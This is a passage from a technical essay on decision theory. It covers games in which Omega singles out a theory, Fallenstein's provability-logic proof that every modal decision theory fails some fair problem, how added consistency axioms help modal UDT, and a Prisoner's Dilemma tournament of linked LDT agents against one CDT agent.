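Omega's tie-break applies only if Omega can tell that the probabilities are exactly equal. Suppose it only counts how often the simulated agent takes each box in a billion runs. Even if the agent treats all the boxes alike, the counts will almost certainly differ a little by chance. Omega would then put the prize in the box with the lowest count. That box is effectively random, so an outsider who didn't know the counts would have only a 10% chance of finding the prize.

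Omega could treat differences that are too small to be statistically significant as ties. The outsider's advantage then returns, but the TDT player can win slightly more than 10% of the time by taking box 1 a little more often than the others. If the difference is too small for Omega to detect, Omega will still put the prize in box 1. The gain shrinks as Omega makes more runs.

Omega could instead read the simulated agent's code and prove that the probabilities are equal, but this can be difficult. A program that draws *k* fair random bits gets one of 2ᵏ equally likely results, and it can't divide these evenly among ten boxes, since no power of two is a multiple of ten. It has to discard some results and draw again, with no fixed limit on the number of draws. The proof is still easy for a simple program, such as one that draws four bits, assigns one of the sixteen results to each box, and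 starts again if it gets any of the other six. For a more convoluted program, there might be no short proof.

TDT agents might also try to exploit the difference between Omega's abilities and an outsider's. *Sneaky Strategies for TDT* suggests that they take one box with very slightly lower probability than the others, and use a *logical coin* to determine which box that is. A logical coin is a mathematical fact that is fixed but very hard to compute, such as a remote digit of π. Omega can compute it and puts the prize in that box. An outsider that can't compute it sees ten apparently equal probabilities, takes box 1, and is usually wrong.

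This strategy removes the outsider's lead, but it doesn't raise the TDT player's chance above 10%. It also works only against outsiders with much less computing power than Omega. An outsider as capable as Omega would keep its lead.

### A version that doesn't mention TDT

In response to the objection that Omega is simply picking on TDT, drnickbone proposed a version whose rules don't mention any theory. Omega forecasts the future, samples agents from it in proportion to their numbers, and puts the prize in the box they are least likely to take. If TDT agents come to dominate the population, nearly all the sampled agents will be TDT agents, and a CDT agent living today will beat a TDT agent living today.

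A commenter thought this was the same game in a different form. If the best theory is the one that spreads, the commenter argued, then Omega is simulating the best theory and putting the money where an agent using it doesn't look, which only shows that even the best theory can lose to Omega. drnickbone wondered whether losing such a game might be a good sign. The commenter answered that how a procedure loses reveals something about it, but different procedures can lose in the same way, so failing this test doesn't show that a theory is good.

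### Learning from repeated games

If every procedure can lose to an outsider, comparing players' winnings is a poor way to judge whether a procedure is rational. We could instead ask what an agent could learn from its own results if it played many such games. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) develops a standard of this kind for agents with limited computing power.

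They begin with a Simplified Adversarial Offer. Option *a*₀ always pays ½. Option *a*₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses *a*₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a deterministic agent knows every logical truth, including what its own program will return, and always chooses the option it knows to be worth more. If it knows it will choose *a*₀, then *a*₁ is worth 1, so it chooses *a*₁. If it knows it will choose *a*₁, then *a*₁ is worth 0, so it chooses *a*₀. Either way it does the opposite of what it knows it will do, so no such agent can exist.

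Researchers who study learning often use a different standard, *regret*. An agent's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it would have earned by following the best of some set of rules. A good learner's average regret should shrink to zero. In the simplified offer this is impossible for a deterministic agent. Suppose that it chooses *a*₀ in a fraction *f* of the rounds. It earns *f*/2 on average, because *a*₁ pays nothing whenever it takes it. Always taking *a*₀ would have earned ½, and taking *a*₁ in every round, with the payoffs held fixed, would have earned *f*. Its average regret is therefore

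max(½, *f*) − *f*/2

This is at least ¼. It equals ¼ when *f* is ½, and the agent then earns ¼ a round, although it could have earned ½ by always taking *a*₀.

An agent that can randomise independently of its environment can reduce its average regret to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that this may be undesirable. In a version of Newcomb's problem, let *p* be the probability that the agent takes option *a*₁. This option pays ¼ + *p*/2, and *a*₂ pays *p*/4 more, so the agent's average regret is *p*²/4. An agent that never takes *a*₁ has no regret and earns ¼, while one that always takes it has a regret of ¼ and earns ¾. Minimising regret lowers what the agent could have earned from the option it didn't take, but also lowers what it actually earns. A causal decision theorist might still defend *a*₂, as in the original problem.

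The new standard uses only the rewards that an agent actually receives. In every round, the agent makes a choice and estimates how much it will earn. It also considers a set of *hypotheses*, each of which recommends a choice and promises a certain reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by doing what it recommends. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

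Oesterheld and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both conditions by holding an auction in every round. Hypotheses bid the rewards they promise, up to the money they have. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the actual reward. A hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Small allowances let it bid again from time to time, so the agent never dismisses a hypothesis after a few unlucky tests.

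In the simplified offer, one hypothesis always recommends *a*₀ and promises ½. It keeps its promise every time, so the agent can't keep rejecting it. The agent's estimates must eventually be at least ½, and its average reward must match them. Since *a*₁ yields nothing when the agent takes it, the agent must choose *a*₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds. More generally, if the agent can easily identify an option that guarantees a certain reward in each round, its long-run average reward will be at least that much. The agent would therefore learn to refuse the Adversarial Offer.

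This standard allows any number of mistakes at the start, so it can't be used to judge whether a single choice was rational. It also puts few constraints on how agents treat each other. Two agents that meet the standard can, but don't have to, settle close to mutual cooperation when they repeatedly play a Prisoner's Dilemma, even though each aims only at its reward in the current round.

Suppose that Omega singles out such an agent in a long series of ten-box games and also lets every player take a guaranteed $200,000 instead of a box. The boxes can't earn the agent more than $100,000 on average, so it will learn to take the guaranteed sum nearly every time. An outsider will keep finding the million. A hypothesis that recommends copying the outsider promises $1,000,000, and the agent has to test it. But when the agent becomes more likely to take box 1 than some other box, Omega foresees this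 and moves the prize. The hypothesis therefore fails its tests, and rejecting it isn't irrational by this standard, however much the outsider wins.

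## A proof that every decision theory has a fair problem it fails

Benja Fallenstein, Soares's co-author, later proved that the trick works against any decision theory, a theorem one reader of drnickbone's post had asked for. The proof needs exact definitions of a decision theory and a problem, and Fallenstein defined both as lists of formulas in *provability logic*. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues had already used this logic in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) to model programs that read each other's source code. Some of their programs cooperate with opponents whose code differs from their own, but never with an opponent that defects.

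### What arithmetic can prove about itself

Peano arithmetic (PA) is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed how to code statements and proofs as numbers, so some statements of arithmetic are in effect about what PA can prove. Provability logic, usually called GL after Gödel and Martin Löb, studies only those statements. Its formulas combine letters that stand for statements with the ordinary connectives (¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", → for "implies", ↔ for "is true exactly when") and one new symbol, a box.

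| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **⊤** | A trivial truth |
| **⊥** | A contradiction |
| **□*p*** | PA proves *p* |
| **□⊥** | PA proves a contradiction, so PA is inconsistent |
| **¬□⊥** | PA is consistent |
| **□□⊥** | PA proves that PA is inconsistent |

Everything PA proves about the whole numbers is true, but PA can't prove every instance of this fact. Löb showed that PA proves "if PA proves *p*, then *p*" only when it already proves *p*. When *p* is a contradiction, this gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that PA can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

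According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical statement of that form. A computer can decide whether GL proves any given formula, which no computer can do for PA.

An agent that reasons about a world containing itself needs definitions that refer to themselves. Such a definition can have no solution, as with *p* ↔ ¬*p*, or be satisfied by every statement, as with *p* ↔ *p*. The *fixed-point theorem*, which de Jongh and Sambin proved independently in 1975, rules out both problems if every *p* on the right-hand side is inside a box. The definition then has a solution that doesn't mention *p*, and GL proves any two solutions equivalent. For example, *p* ↔ ¬□*p* defines a statement that is true exactly when PA doesn't prove it. Its solution is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.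 *A primer on provability logic* extends the theorem to several statements defined in terms of one another, which is the form that decision theory needs.

### Agents and worlds as lists of formulas

Fallenstein's definitions come in two pairs:

- A *modal agent* with *m* actions is a list of formulas A₁, …, Aₘ, where Aᵢ means that the agent takes action *i*. GL must prove that exactly one of them is true.
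- A *modal universe* with *n* levels of outcome is a list U₁, …, Uₙ, where U₁ means that the best outcome occurs, U₂ the second-best, and so on. Again, GL must prove that exactly one is true.
- A *modal decision problem* P is a universe with a blank for the agent. Pⱼ(*a*) means that an agent whose actions are *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₘ) gets outcome *j*.
- A *modal decision theory* T is an agent with a blank for the universe. Tᵢ(*u*) means that the theory takes action *i* in the universe *u* = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ), and every letter of *u* must be inside a box.

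In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, let action 1 be taking one box and action 2 be taking both. Taking one box always leads to the better of the two possible outcomes, so the whole problem in this notation is P₁(*a*) = *a*₁ and P₂(*a*) = *a*₂.

The box requirement applies to theories but not to problems. A commenter on *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* described this as the natural counterpart of the situation with real programs, where the universe can run the agent but the agent must reason abstractly about the universe by looking for proofs.

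Without the restriction, some theories would have no answer to some problems. For example, suppose a theory takes action 1 exactly when the worse outcome occurs. In Newcomb's problem, the worse outcome occurs exactly when the agent takes action 2, so this theory would take action 1 exactly when it takes action 2.

With the restriction, this can't happen. If a theory T faces a problem P, its action A has to satisfy

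A ↔ T(P(A))

where ↔ between two lists means that they match item by item. T puts its whole input inside boxes, so A appears only inside boxes on the right, and the fixed-point theorem supplies a unique solution. Every modal theory therefore takes a definite action in every modal problem and gets a definite outcome. This also disposes of the worry that Omega would need an endless series of simulations within simulations, at least for theories of this kind.

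### Fairness as a formula

For lists of actions *a* and *b*, the condition that agents who act alike get the same outcome becomes

(*a* ↔ *b*) → (P(*a*) ↔ P(*b*))

A problem is *provably extensional* if GL proves this formula. The proof is immediate if P never puts the agent's action inside a box, because the formula is then a rule of ordinary logic. Newcomb's problem, as written above, is provably extensional for this reason.

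Problems that put the action inside a box may fail the test. Suppose a predictor gives an agent the best outcome if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and the second-best outcome otherwise. One agent always takes action 1, and PA easily proves it. Another takes action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. PA is consistent, so this agent also takes action 1, but PA can't prove that it will. The two agents therefore get different outcomes for the same action. The case resembles Agent Simulates Predictor, where the predictor can follow only some players' reasoning.

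### Building the problem

Fallenstein calls the problem that defeats a given theory T the "evil" problem for T. The problem must offer at least two actions and have at least two possible outcomes that differ in value.

The construction starts with a scoring rule, F, that compares the actions of two agents, *a* and *b*:

F₁(*a*, *b*) = ¬(*a* ↔ *b*)

F₂(*a*, *b*) = (*a* ↔ *b*)

Agent *a* gets the best outcome if the two act differently and the second-best if they act alike. Lower outcomes never occur, so their formulas are all ⊥.

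The next step is to find out what T would do in the game that this rule will produce. Call that action B. If T is playing, both actions that the rule compares are B, so B has to satisfy

B ↔ T(F(B, B))

T's input appears only inside boxes, so a solution exists, and in this case we can write it down. B always agrees with itself, so F₁(B, B) is equivalent to ⊥ and F₂(B, B) to ⊤. B therefore does whatever T does in a universe where the second-best outcome is certain.

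The last step is to put B into the scoring rule permanently and leave a blank only for the player:

P(*a*) = F(*a*, B)

B no longer depends on who plays. It is a fixed formula, like a record of a simulation that Omega ran before anyone entered the room. Three facts complete the proof:

- P is fair, because the player's action *a* appears only outside boxes.
- B is T's action in P itself. P(B) is the same as F(B, B), so the equation that defines B also states that B ↔ T(P(B)).
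- T gets the second-best outcome, because it acts as B does. Any player who takes a different action gets the best.

The rival that beats T can be as simple as "always take action 2", which gets the best outcome if B is action 1. This counts as a modal theory because it never refers to the universe, so it has no letters that would need to be inside boxes.

### A theory that searches for proofs

The construction is easier to follow with a particular theory in place of T. Vladimir Slepnev proposed a version of UDT in provability logic, and *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* introduces it with an agent that has one goal, *b*, and one choice, whether to make a statement *a* true:

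*a* ↔ □(*a* → *b*)

The agent makes *a* true exactly when PA proves that doing so would achieve the goal. If the world grants the goal when *a* is true, then *a* → *b* is trivially provable, so the agent makes *a* true and succeeds. If the world grants the goal when *a* is false, the agent would make *a* true only if PA proved that *a* is false. PA proves no falsehoods, so *a* is false and the agent succeeds again. The agent's choice doesn't cause anything in the ordinary sense in either case, because the statements involved are all fixed statements about numbers.

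*Modal UDT* extends this idea to any number of actions and outcomes. In the form Fallenstein uses, it works as follows:

1. Start with the best outcome. For each action in order, check whether PA proves that taking the action implies getting that outcome. Take the first action for which it does.
2. If there is no such action, do the same for the second-best outcome, then the third, and so on.
3. If every search fails, take action 1.

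An ordinary computer couldn't run this procedure directly, because it might search forever for a proof that doesn't exist. The definition assumes a device that correctly reports whether a proof exists. But a computer can work out what modal UDT does in a given problem, because the answer is a formula of GL. Mihaly Barasz and Marcello Herreshoff wrote such a program to check the matches between modal agents in their paper with Christiano and others.

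In Newcomb's problem, modal UDT stops at its first search. The best outcome occurs exactly when the agent takes one box, so PA proves that taking one box leads to it.

### Modal UDT in its own evil problem

Now let T be modal UDT, with two actions and two outcomes. PA proves that modal UDT acts as modal UDT does, so when modal UDT is the player, PA proves that U₁ is false and U₂ is true. The searches go as follows.

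| Search | What PA would have to prove | Does it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Best outcome, action 1** | A₁ → U₁ | No |
| **Best outcome, action 2** | A₂ → U₁ | No |
| **Second-best outcome, action 1** | A₁ → U₂ | Yes |

Since PA proves U₁ false, it can prove A₁ → U₁ only by proving that the agent doesn't take action 1. But if PA proved that, the search would succeed and the agent would take action 1, so PA would have proved something false. PA never does, so the search fails. The next search fails for the same reason, because a proof that the agent doesn't take action 2 would make the agent take it. The third search succeeds, since PA proves that U₂ is true whatever the agent does.

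Modal UDT therefore takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome, while a player who always takes action 2 gets the best. Modal UDT takes action 1 only because it checks the actions in numerical order and, as far as PA can prove, they are equally good. An arbitrary tie-break also decides where the prize goes in the ten-box game.

This argument relies on the fact that PA proves no falsehoods, which PA itself can't prove. It is therefore worth working out what PA can establish about modal UDT's choice. Let *q* be the statement that modal UDT takes action 2. Not taking action 1 is the same as taking action 2, so the first search looks for a proof of *q* and the next for a proof of ¬*q*. Modal UDT takes action 2 exactly when the first of these fails and the other succeeds:

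*q* ↔ ¬□*q* ∧ □¬*q*

Every *q* on the right is inside a box, so this has a unique solution, which takes two steps to find.

Suppose PA proves *q*. By the formula above, *q* implies ¬□*q*, so PA also proves that it doesn't prove *q*. But whenever PA proves something, it also proves that it proves it. PA would then be inconsistent. Conversely, an inconsistent PA proves everything, including *q*. So □*q* is equivalent to □⊥, and the formula becomes

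*q* ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □¬*q*

Now suppose PA proves ¬*q*. It also proves that it does so, which makes □¬*q* true. By the new formula, *q* could then be false only if PA were inconsistent, so PA proves □⊥, its own inconsistency. Conversely, if PA proves □⊥, it proves ¬*q*, because *q* requires PA to be consistent. So □¬*q* is equivalent to □□⊥, and

*q* ↔ ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥

Modal UDT takes action 2 exactly when PA is consistent and proves its own inconsistency. This never happens, because PA proves only true statements and is in fact consistent. But PA can't refute *q*, because the last step showed that it could do so only if it proved its own inconsistency.

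"Always take action 2" gets the best outcome exactly when modal UDT doesn't take action 2, that is, when *q* is false. So this player does get the best outcome, but PA can't prove it. Modal UDT misses the better outcome because its axioms are too weak to prove what outcome another player gets. Further axioms might remove this limitation.

### The same payoffs with a different result

The two constant theories, "always take action 1" and "always take action 2", have evil problems of their own, which give the following results.

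| Whose evil problem | Action that gets the best outcome | Always 1 gets | Always 2 gets | Modal UDT gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always 1** | 2 | Second-best | Best | Best |
| **Always 2** | 1 | Best | Second-best | Best |
| **Modal UDT** | 2 | Second-best | Best | Second-best |

The top and bottom problems give the same outcome for each action, but modal UDT chooses correctly in only one of them. In the evil problem for "always 1", PA easily proves that action 2 gets the best outcome. In modal UDT's own problem, the outcome of action 2 depends on what modal UDT does, and PA can't prove what it does. Fairness guarantees that each action has a single outcome, but a player may still be unable to find out what that outcome is.

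The middle problem pays the best outcome for action 1 and the second-best for action 2, which makes it Newcomb's problem as written above. Newcomb's problem is therefore the evil problem for an agent that always takes both boxes. This gives some support to the old complaint that the game is set against two-boxers, but defenders of any theory can make the same complaint about its evil problem. The formulas don't specify whether Omega set the payoffs by simulating a two-boxer or by predicting whoever is playing.

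Whether modal UDT makes a mistake in the bottom problem depends on the comparison. A player who always takes action 2 would do better in its place. But PA proves that if modal UDT itself took action 2, it would still get the second-best outcome, because B would also be action 2. *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* uses the second kind of comparison. It suggests that, intuitively, a problem is fair if each choice provably implies some outcome for the agent that makes it. Modal UDT's evil problem also passes this test, and by this standard modal UDT loses nothing, since both of its actions provably lead to the same result.

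### How much the theorem covers

The theorem states that for every modal decision theory with at least two actions and two levels of outcome, there is a provably extensional problem in which that theory gets the second-best outcome and some constant theory gets the best.

Every decision theory fails on some problem, but no single problem defeats every theory. The winning theory also varies from problem to problem, so the theorem doesn't identify a better theory to adopt. For example, "Always take action 2" beats modal UDT in one game and loses to it in Newcomb's problem.

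The proof also doesn't specify the size of the loss. It only ranks outcomes, so the gap between the best and the second-best could be a dollar or a million dollars. The proof would still work if F gave matching players the worst outcome instead of the second-best.

The formalism is narrow in other ways. A modal agent makes one choice from a finite list, without tossing coins, receiving observations or weighing probabilities. Supporters of CDT, EDT and TDT don't usually describe them as lists of modal formulas, so the theorem applies only to versions translated into that form. The basic trick requires much less than provability logic, though, and the ten-box game works even against players who toss coins.

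The theorem also doesn't show how often anyone would meet an evil problem. A theory could fail only in its own evil problem and do well in every game that people play, while "always take action 2" fails whenever action 1 has the higher payoff. Comparing the two theories overall would require weighting problems by likelihood or importance, and provability logic doesn't supply those weights.

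## What a stronger reasoner can recover, and where that stops

Modal UDT loses its own evil problem because Peano arithmetic (PA) can't prove that action 2 leads to a better outcome. The day after presenting the evil problems, Fallenstein proved that adding axioms can fix this for any single fair game. For every provably extensional problem, adding some true axiom to PA lets modal UDT get the best outcome any agent can get there. Fallenstein, Soares and Kenny Easwaran had already proved a version for agents that look only for proofs up to a fixed length.

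This is consistent with the theorem about evil problems. An evil problem is a game designed to beat a given theory, whereas Fallenstein starts with a game and picks an axiom to suit it. Adding the axiom gives the agent a new theory, which has its own evil problem.

### An axiom that states the payoffs

The axiom φ lists the outcome of each action. In modal UDT's evil problem, for example, it states that an agent who always takes action 1 gets the second-best outcome and one who always takes action 2 gets the best.

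PA with the extra axiom φ proves a statement ψ exactly when PA alone proves φ → ψ. The agent can therefore use φ by searching for proofs of φ → ψ instead of ψ, and it remains a modal theory.

Let *j*\* be the best outcome that any action leads to, and let *i*\* be the first action that leads to it. The proof has three steps:

1. No agent can do better than *j*\*. Every agent takes some action, and in a fair problem it gets the outcome that belongs to that action.
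2. Modal UDT's search succeeds at *i*\* and *j*\* if it hasn't already stopped. An agent that takes *i*\* acts like one that always takes *i*\*, so GL proves that both get the same outcome, and φ states that this outcome is *j*\*.
3. Stopping earlier can't lead to a worse result. If an earlier search finds a proof that some action leads to some outcome, the agent takes that action. PA and φ prove only truths, so the agent really gets that outcome. Modal UDT starts with the best outcomes, so this one is at least as good as *j*\*.

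The last step relies on φ being true. A wrong list of payoffs can lead the agent to the wrong action.

Unsurprisingly, an agent does well when given the payoff table. Two improvements make the result more interesting by letting the agent do well with much less information.

### Doing as well as a rival

*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger version that "Paul" had suggested in a comment. This is almost certainly Paul Christiano, who worked with Fallenstein on the paper by Barasz and colleagues. If modal UDT's axioms are true and can prove that a rival theory takes a particular action in a fair problem and gets a particular outcome, modal UDT does at least as well as the rival.

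The proof is similar. The axioms imply that the rival's action leads to the rival's outcome, so by fairness they also imply that modal UDT would get this outcome by taking the same action. Modal UDT either finds a proof of this or stops earlier at a proof that some action leads to an outcome at least as good.

The agent now needs only one line of the payoff table, but it has to know both the rival's action and the rival's outcome. In modal UDT's evil problem, PA easily proves that the rival "always take action 2" takes action 2, but it can't prove what outcome that rival gets.

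Christiano thought that UDT should be able to match any competitor in a fair problem once it could take the competitor's choice into account, and that it was essentially the only theory with this property. He offered this as an intuition and didn't prove that UDT was unique.

### Axioms that work for any game

Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff then found that the axioms needn't mention the game or the rival. The notation □ⁿ⊥ means a contradiction with *n* boxes in front of it, so □²⊥ is □□⊥. PA proves no falsehoods, so all these statements are false and their negations, ¬□ⁿ⊥, are true. Each negation is stronger than the one before.

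These negations are enough because every formula of provability logic without sentence letters is equivalent to some combination of □¹⊥, □²⊥ and so on, up to a finite number of boxes. If *n* is at least that number, ¬□ⁿ⊥ implies that every statement in the combination is false, and a simple calculation then gives the formula's truth value. The payoff list φ is a formula of this kind, so a strong enough consistency axiom proves it. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* first calls this equivalence an unpublished folk theorem, then notes that the logician George Boolos had proved it.

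Modal UDT can win any provably fair game if it reasons in PA plus a strong enough consistency axiom. The required strength *n* depends on the game, but any larger *n* also works. A single axiom is therefore enough for any finite list of provably fair games, but no single axiom is enough for all of them.

### The two-action game again

In modal UDT's own evil problem, the statement *q* that it takes action 2 is equivalent to ¬□⊥ ∧ □□⊥.

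We can strengthen the agent by adding the axiom that PA doesn't prove its own inconsistency (¬□²⊥). This contradicts the second half of the formula, so the agent can prove that the original modal UDT takes action 1, and then that action 2 gets the best outcome.

The strengthened agent first searches for a proof that action 1 leads to the best outcome. This search still fails, because the agent's axioms are true. The agent then searches for a proof that action 2 leads to the best outcome. This search now succeeds, and the agent wins.

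The weaker axiom ¬□⊥, that PA is consistent, would also be enough here, although it doesn't refute *q* by itself. An agent with this axiom takes action 2 only if its first search fails. If PA together with the axiom were inconsistent, the two would prove everything and the first search would succeed. Taking action 2 therefore implies that PA and the axiom are consistent together, which is what ¬□²⊥ states. The agent can follow this reasoning before it chooses, so it can prove that action 2 would get it the best outcome.

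But the agent with ¬□²⊥ has an evil problem too. The same calculation as before shows that it takes action 2 there exactly when

¬□³⊥ ∧ □⁴⊥

The formula is false, so the agent takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. The agent's axioms can't refute the formula. An agent with the axiom ¬□⁴⊥ can refute it and wins this game, but loses the game designed to single it out.

| Game built against | Modal UDT with PA | Modal UDT with ¬□²⊥ | Modal UDT with ¬□⁴⊥ |
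|---|---|---|---|
| **Modal UDT with PA** | Second-best | Best | Best |
| **Modal UDT with ¬□²⊥** | Second-best | Second-best | Best |
| **Modal UDT with ¬□⁴⊥** | Second-best | Second-best | Second-best |

Action 2 gets the best outcome in all three games. The agents differ only in how much they can prove about one another.

An agent that instead adopted all the consistency axioms at once would get the best outcome in every provably fair modal problem, since each problem needs only one of them. This doesn't contradict the theorem about evil problems, because the agent would no longer be a modal theory. No formula of provability logic can express what follows from infinitely many axioms of this kind, so no modal problem can describe what the agent would do. But in a richer language that could describe its choice, someone could build an evil problem for it in the usual way.

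### Does the winner only think longer?

A possible excuse for the losers in the table is that they didn't think for long enough. Christiano made this argument in a discussion of the evil problems. (The commenter describes the standard of matching a rival as his own proposal, so he is the same Paul.) He had first suggested that an agent with private coins might escape them, and someone replied with drnickbone's box game, in which coins don't let a player catch up with an outsider.

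He replied that the game relies on a computational trick. To locate the prize, a CDT player has to work out what the UDT agent does, so it has to think for strictly longer than the UDT agent. Nobody would be surprised if a CDT agent with eleven years to think beat a UDT agent with ten. The UDT agent could do equally well if it were told what the CDT player had decided. He concluded that the CDT player wins because it knows something the UDT agent doesn't, not because it is wiser.

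This seems right about wisdom, but the winner doesn't always think longer. "Always take action 2" wins all three games in the table without proving anything. In drnickbone's Problem 1, a CDT player takes both boxes without working out what the simulated agent did. Both players do well because their fixed habits happen to suit these games, but in Newcomb's problem the same habits keep them from getting the better outcome.

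The loser doesn't always lack information. In the ten-box game, a TDT player can work out where the prize is but can't use this knowledge. Telling a UDT player what the CDT player chose helps only if Omega didn't tell the simulated agent, because then the UDT player's choice is no longer linked to the simulated agent's.

Christiano then described a version of Newcomb's problem in which knowing the CDT agent's choice doesn't help. The probability that the large box holds the million equals the probability that a UDT agent would take one box after hearing that the CDT agent takes both. A UDT player who has heard the same thing is still linked to the agent that Omega considers, so it gets $1,000 less than the CDT player, as in Problem 1.

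The formal games have the same limit. Suppose someone gave modal UDT a new axiom implying that action 2 gets the best outcome in the game built against the agent with that axiom. The agent would prove this and take action 2. But the game gives the best outcome only to players who act differently from this agent, so action 2 would get the second-best outcome and the axiom would be false. The agent cannot learn how to win from any true axiom if the game is computed from the agent together with that axiom. Its ignorance comes from the way the game is built, so more thinking would not remove it if the game were computed from the agent with that extra thinking included.

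### Games that reward a proof

Fallenstein's optimality theorem covers only provably fair games. It doesn't cover games in which a predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and rewards the agent on that basis, which puts the agent's action inside a provability operator (□).

Stronger axioms sometimes help in these games too. In one of Fallenstein's examples, action 2 always leads to the middle of three outcomes. Action 1 leads to the worst outcome if PA proves that the agent won't take it, and to the best outcome otherwise. PA proves no falsehoods, so any agent that takes action 1 gets the best outcome. But modal UDT with plain PA takes action 2. It can prove that if it takes action 1, then PA proves that it won't, so it concludes that action 1 leads to the worst outcome.

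Adding the axiom that PA is consistent fixes this. An inconsistent PA would prove everything, so modal UDT's first search would succeed and the agent would take action 1. PA can prove this implication, so if it also proved that the agent won't take action 1, it would prove its own consistency, which only an inconsistent PA can do. With the new axiom, the agent can rule out such a proof, and it takes action 1.

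This game is fair in practice, since everyone who takes the same action gets the same outcome, but GL can't prove that it is fair. Suppose one agent always takes action 1 and another takes action 1 exactly when PA is consistent. Both take action 1 and get the best outcome. GL can't prove that their outcomes are the same, because it can't prove that a consistent PA never proves its own inconsistency.

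### Two games that no modal theory can both win

Patrick LaVictoire, another of Barasz's co-authors, worked out a harder case with Herreshoff. It consists of two games, each with two actions and two outcomes, one good and one bad:

- In the first game, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 1 (□A₁).
- In the second game, the outcome is good exactly when PA proves that the agent takes action 2 (□A₂).

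LaVictoire proved that no modal theory can win both games, even though "always take action 1" wins the first and "always take action 2" wins the second. The result may be surprising because an agent that could tell the games apart might seem able to win both by taking the winning action in each.

The proof starts with the lemma that if PA were inconsistent, a modal theory would take the same action in both games. A modal theory refers to its game only inside boxes. An inconsistent PA proves everything, so every boxed statement would be true in both games. The theory's formulas would then have the same truth values, so it would choose the same action.

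Now suppose that some modal theory wins both games.

1. PA proves that the theory takes action 1 in the first game and action 2 in the second, since this is what winning requires.
2. PA therefore proves that the theory acts differently in the two games.
3. PA can also prove the lemma. If the theory acts differently in the two games, PA must be consistent.
4. PA therefore proves its own consistency.

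By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent PA can do this. PA is consistent, so no modal theory wins both games.

Modal UDT with plain PA wins the first game. In the second, it takes action 2 but still gets the bad outcome, because PA can't prove that it takes action 2. If PA were inconsistent, the agent's first search would succeed and it would take action 1, so a proof that it takes action 2 would also prove that PA is consistent.

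More axioms can't help an agent win both games, because the proof covers every modal theory, including every strengthened version of modal UDT. A commenter on *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* thought that a stronger predictor would help, and that some modal agent could win both games if the games rewarded proofs in PA+100 instead of PA. Here PA+1 is PA with the axiom that PA is consistent, PA+2 is PA+1 with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on.

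But LaVictoire's argument still applies, with a small change. If PA+100 were inconsistent, it would prove that the agent takes each action, so both games would give the good outcome. PA could verify this, and a modal theory, whose action depends only on what PA proves about its game, would act the same way in both. If a theory won both games, PA+100 could therefore prove its own consistency, which is impossible because PA+100 is consistent.

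*PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* also considers an *escalating* version of modal UDT. Each time a search fails, the agent moves to the next system in the series, so its later searches can use the consistency of the earlier systems. LaVictoire had conjectured that a predictor whose system was stronger than any the agent used could always predict what the agent would do. The post gives a counterexample. It also gives another game with such a predictor, in which an agent that always takes the same action does better than escalating modal UDT.

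The optimality theorem covers what LaVictoire calls truly one-player games, in which the agent reasons about its world but the world only runs the agent. The theorem no longer applies once another player also reasons about the agent. LaVictoire gives two such games, each of which resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma opponent. The first opponent cooperates if it can prove that the agent will cooperate, and the second cooperates if it can prove that the agent will defect. It is easy to get either one to cooperate, but no modal theory can get both to cooperate.

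## One outsider in a tournament of linked players

In drnickbone's box games and Fallenstein's evil problems, somebody computes the payoffs from one particular procedure. Linked players can fall behind an outsider even without this, because so many of the other players reason as they do. The usual example comes from Wei Dai. Yudkowsky (2016) discusses it in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* as a challenge to the claim that LDT does better than CDT.

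A hundred agents each play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the others. Ninety-nine run the same LDT procedure, and the other is a CDT agent. They can't see each other's code, so an LDT agent doesn't know which opponent is the outsider and has to treat them all alike.

Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the game between two copies (2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). If the LDT agents cooperate, each of them gets 2 from each of the other 98 and nothing from the CDT agent, for a total of 196. The CDT agent defects and gets 3 from each of its 99 opponents, for a total of 297. If the LDT agents defected too, every agent would get 99.

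Jaime Sevilla Molina, who proposed these payoffs in a comment on Yudkowsky's article, gave an LDT agent 198 for cooperating and 100 for defecting. He overlooked the CDT agent's defection in the first figure and counted one game too many in the second. With both figures corrected, cooperating still earns the LDT agents almost twice as much as defecting, so they cooperate, and the CDT agent finishes 101 points ahead of each of them.

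### When cooperating pays

An LDT agent's choice depends on how many of its opponents are linked to it. Suppose it faces *m* linked opponents and *r* outsiders who always defect. If its procedure returns "cooperate", it gets 2 from each linked opponent and nothing from the outsiders. If its procedure returns "defect", it gets 1 from every opponent.

Cooperate: 2*m*

Defect: *m* + *r*

Cooperating therefore pays when *m* is greater than *r*. In Dai's tournament *m* is 98 and *r* is 1, so the choice isn't close.

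The threshold is this simple only because of the payoffs. If mutual cooperation pays R, mutual defection pays P, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets S, cooperating pays when

*m*(R − P) > *r*(P − S)

The left side is the group's gain from its members cooperating with each other, and the right side is its loss to the outsiders. With the payoffs above, each bracket equals 1.

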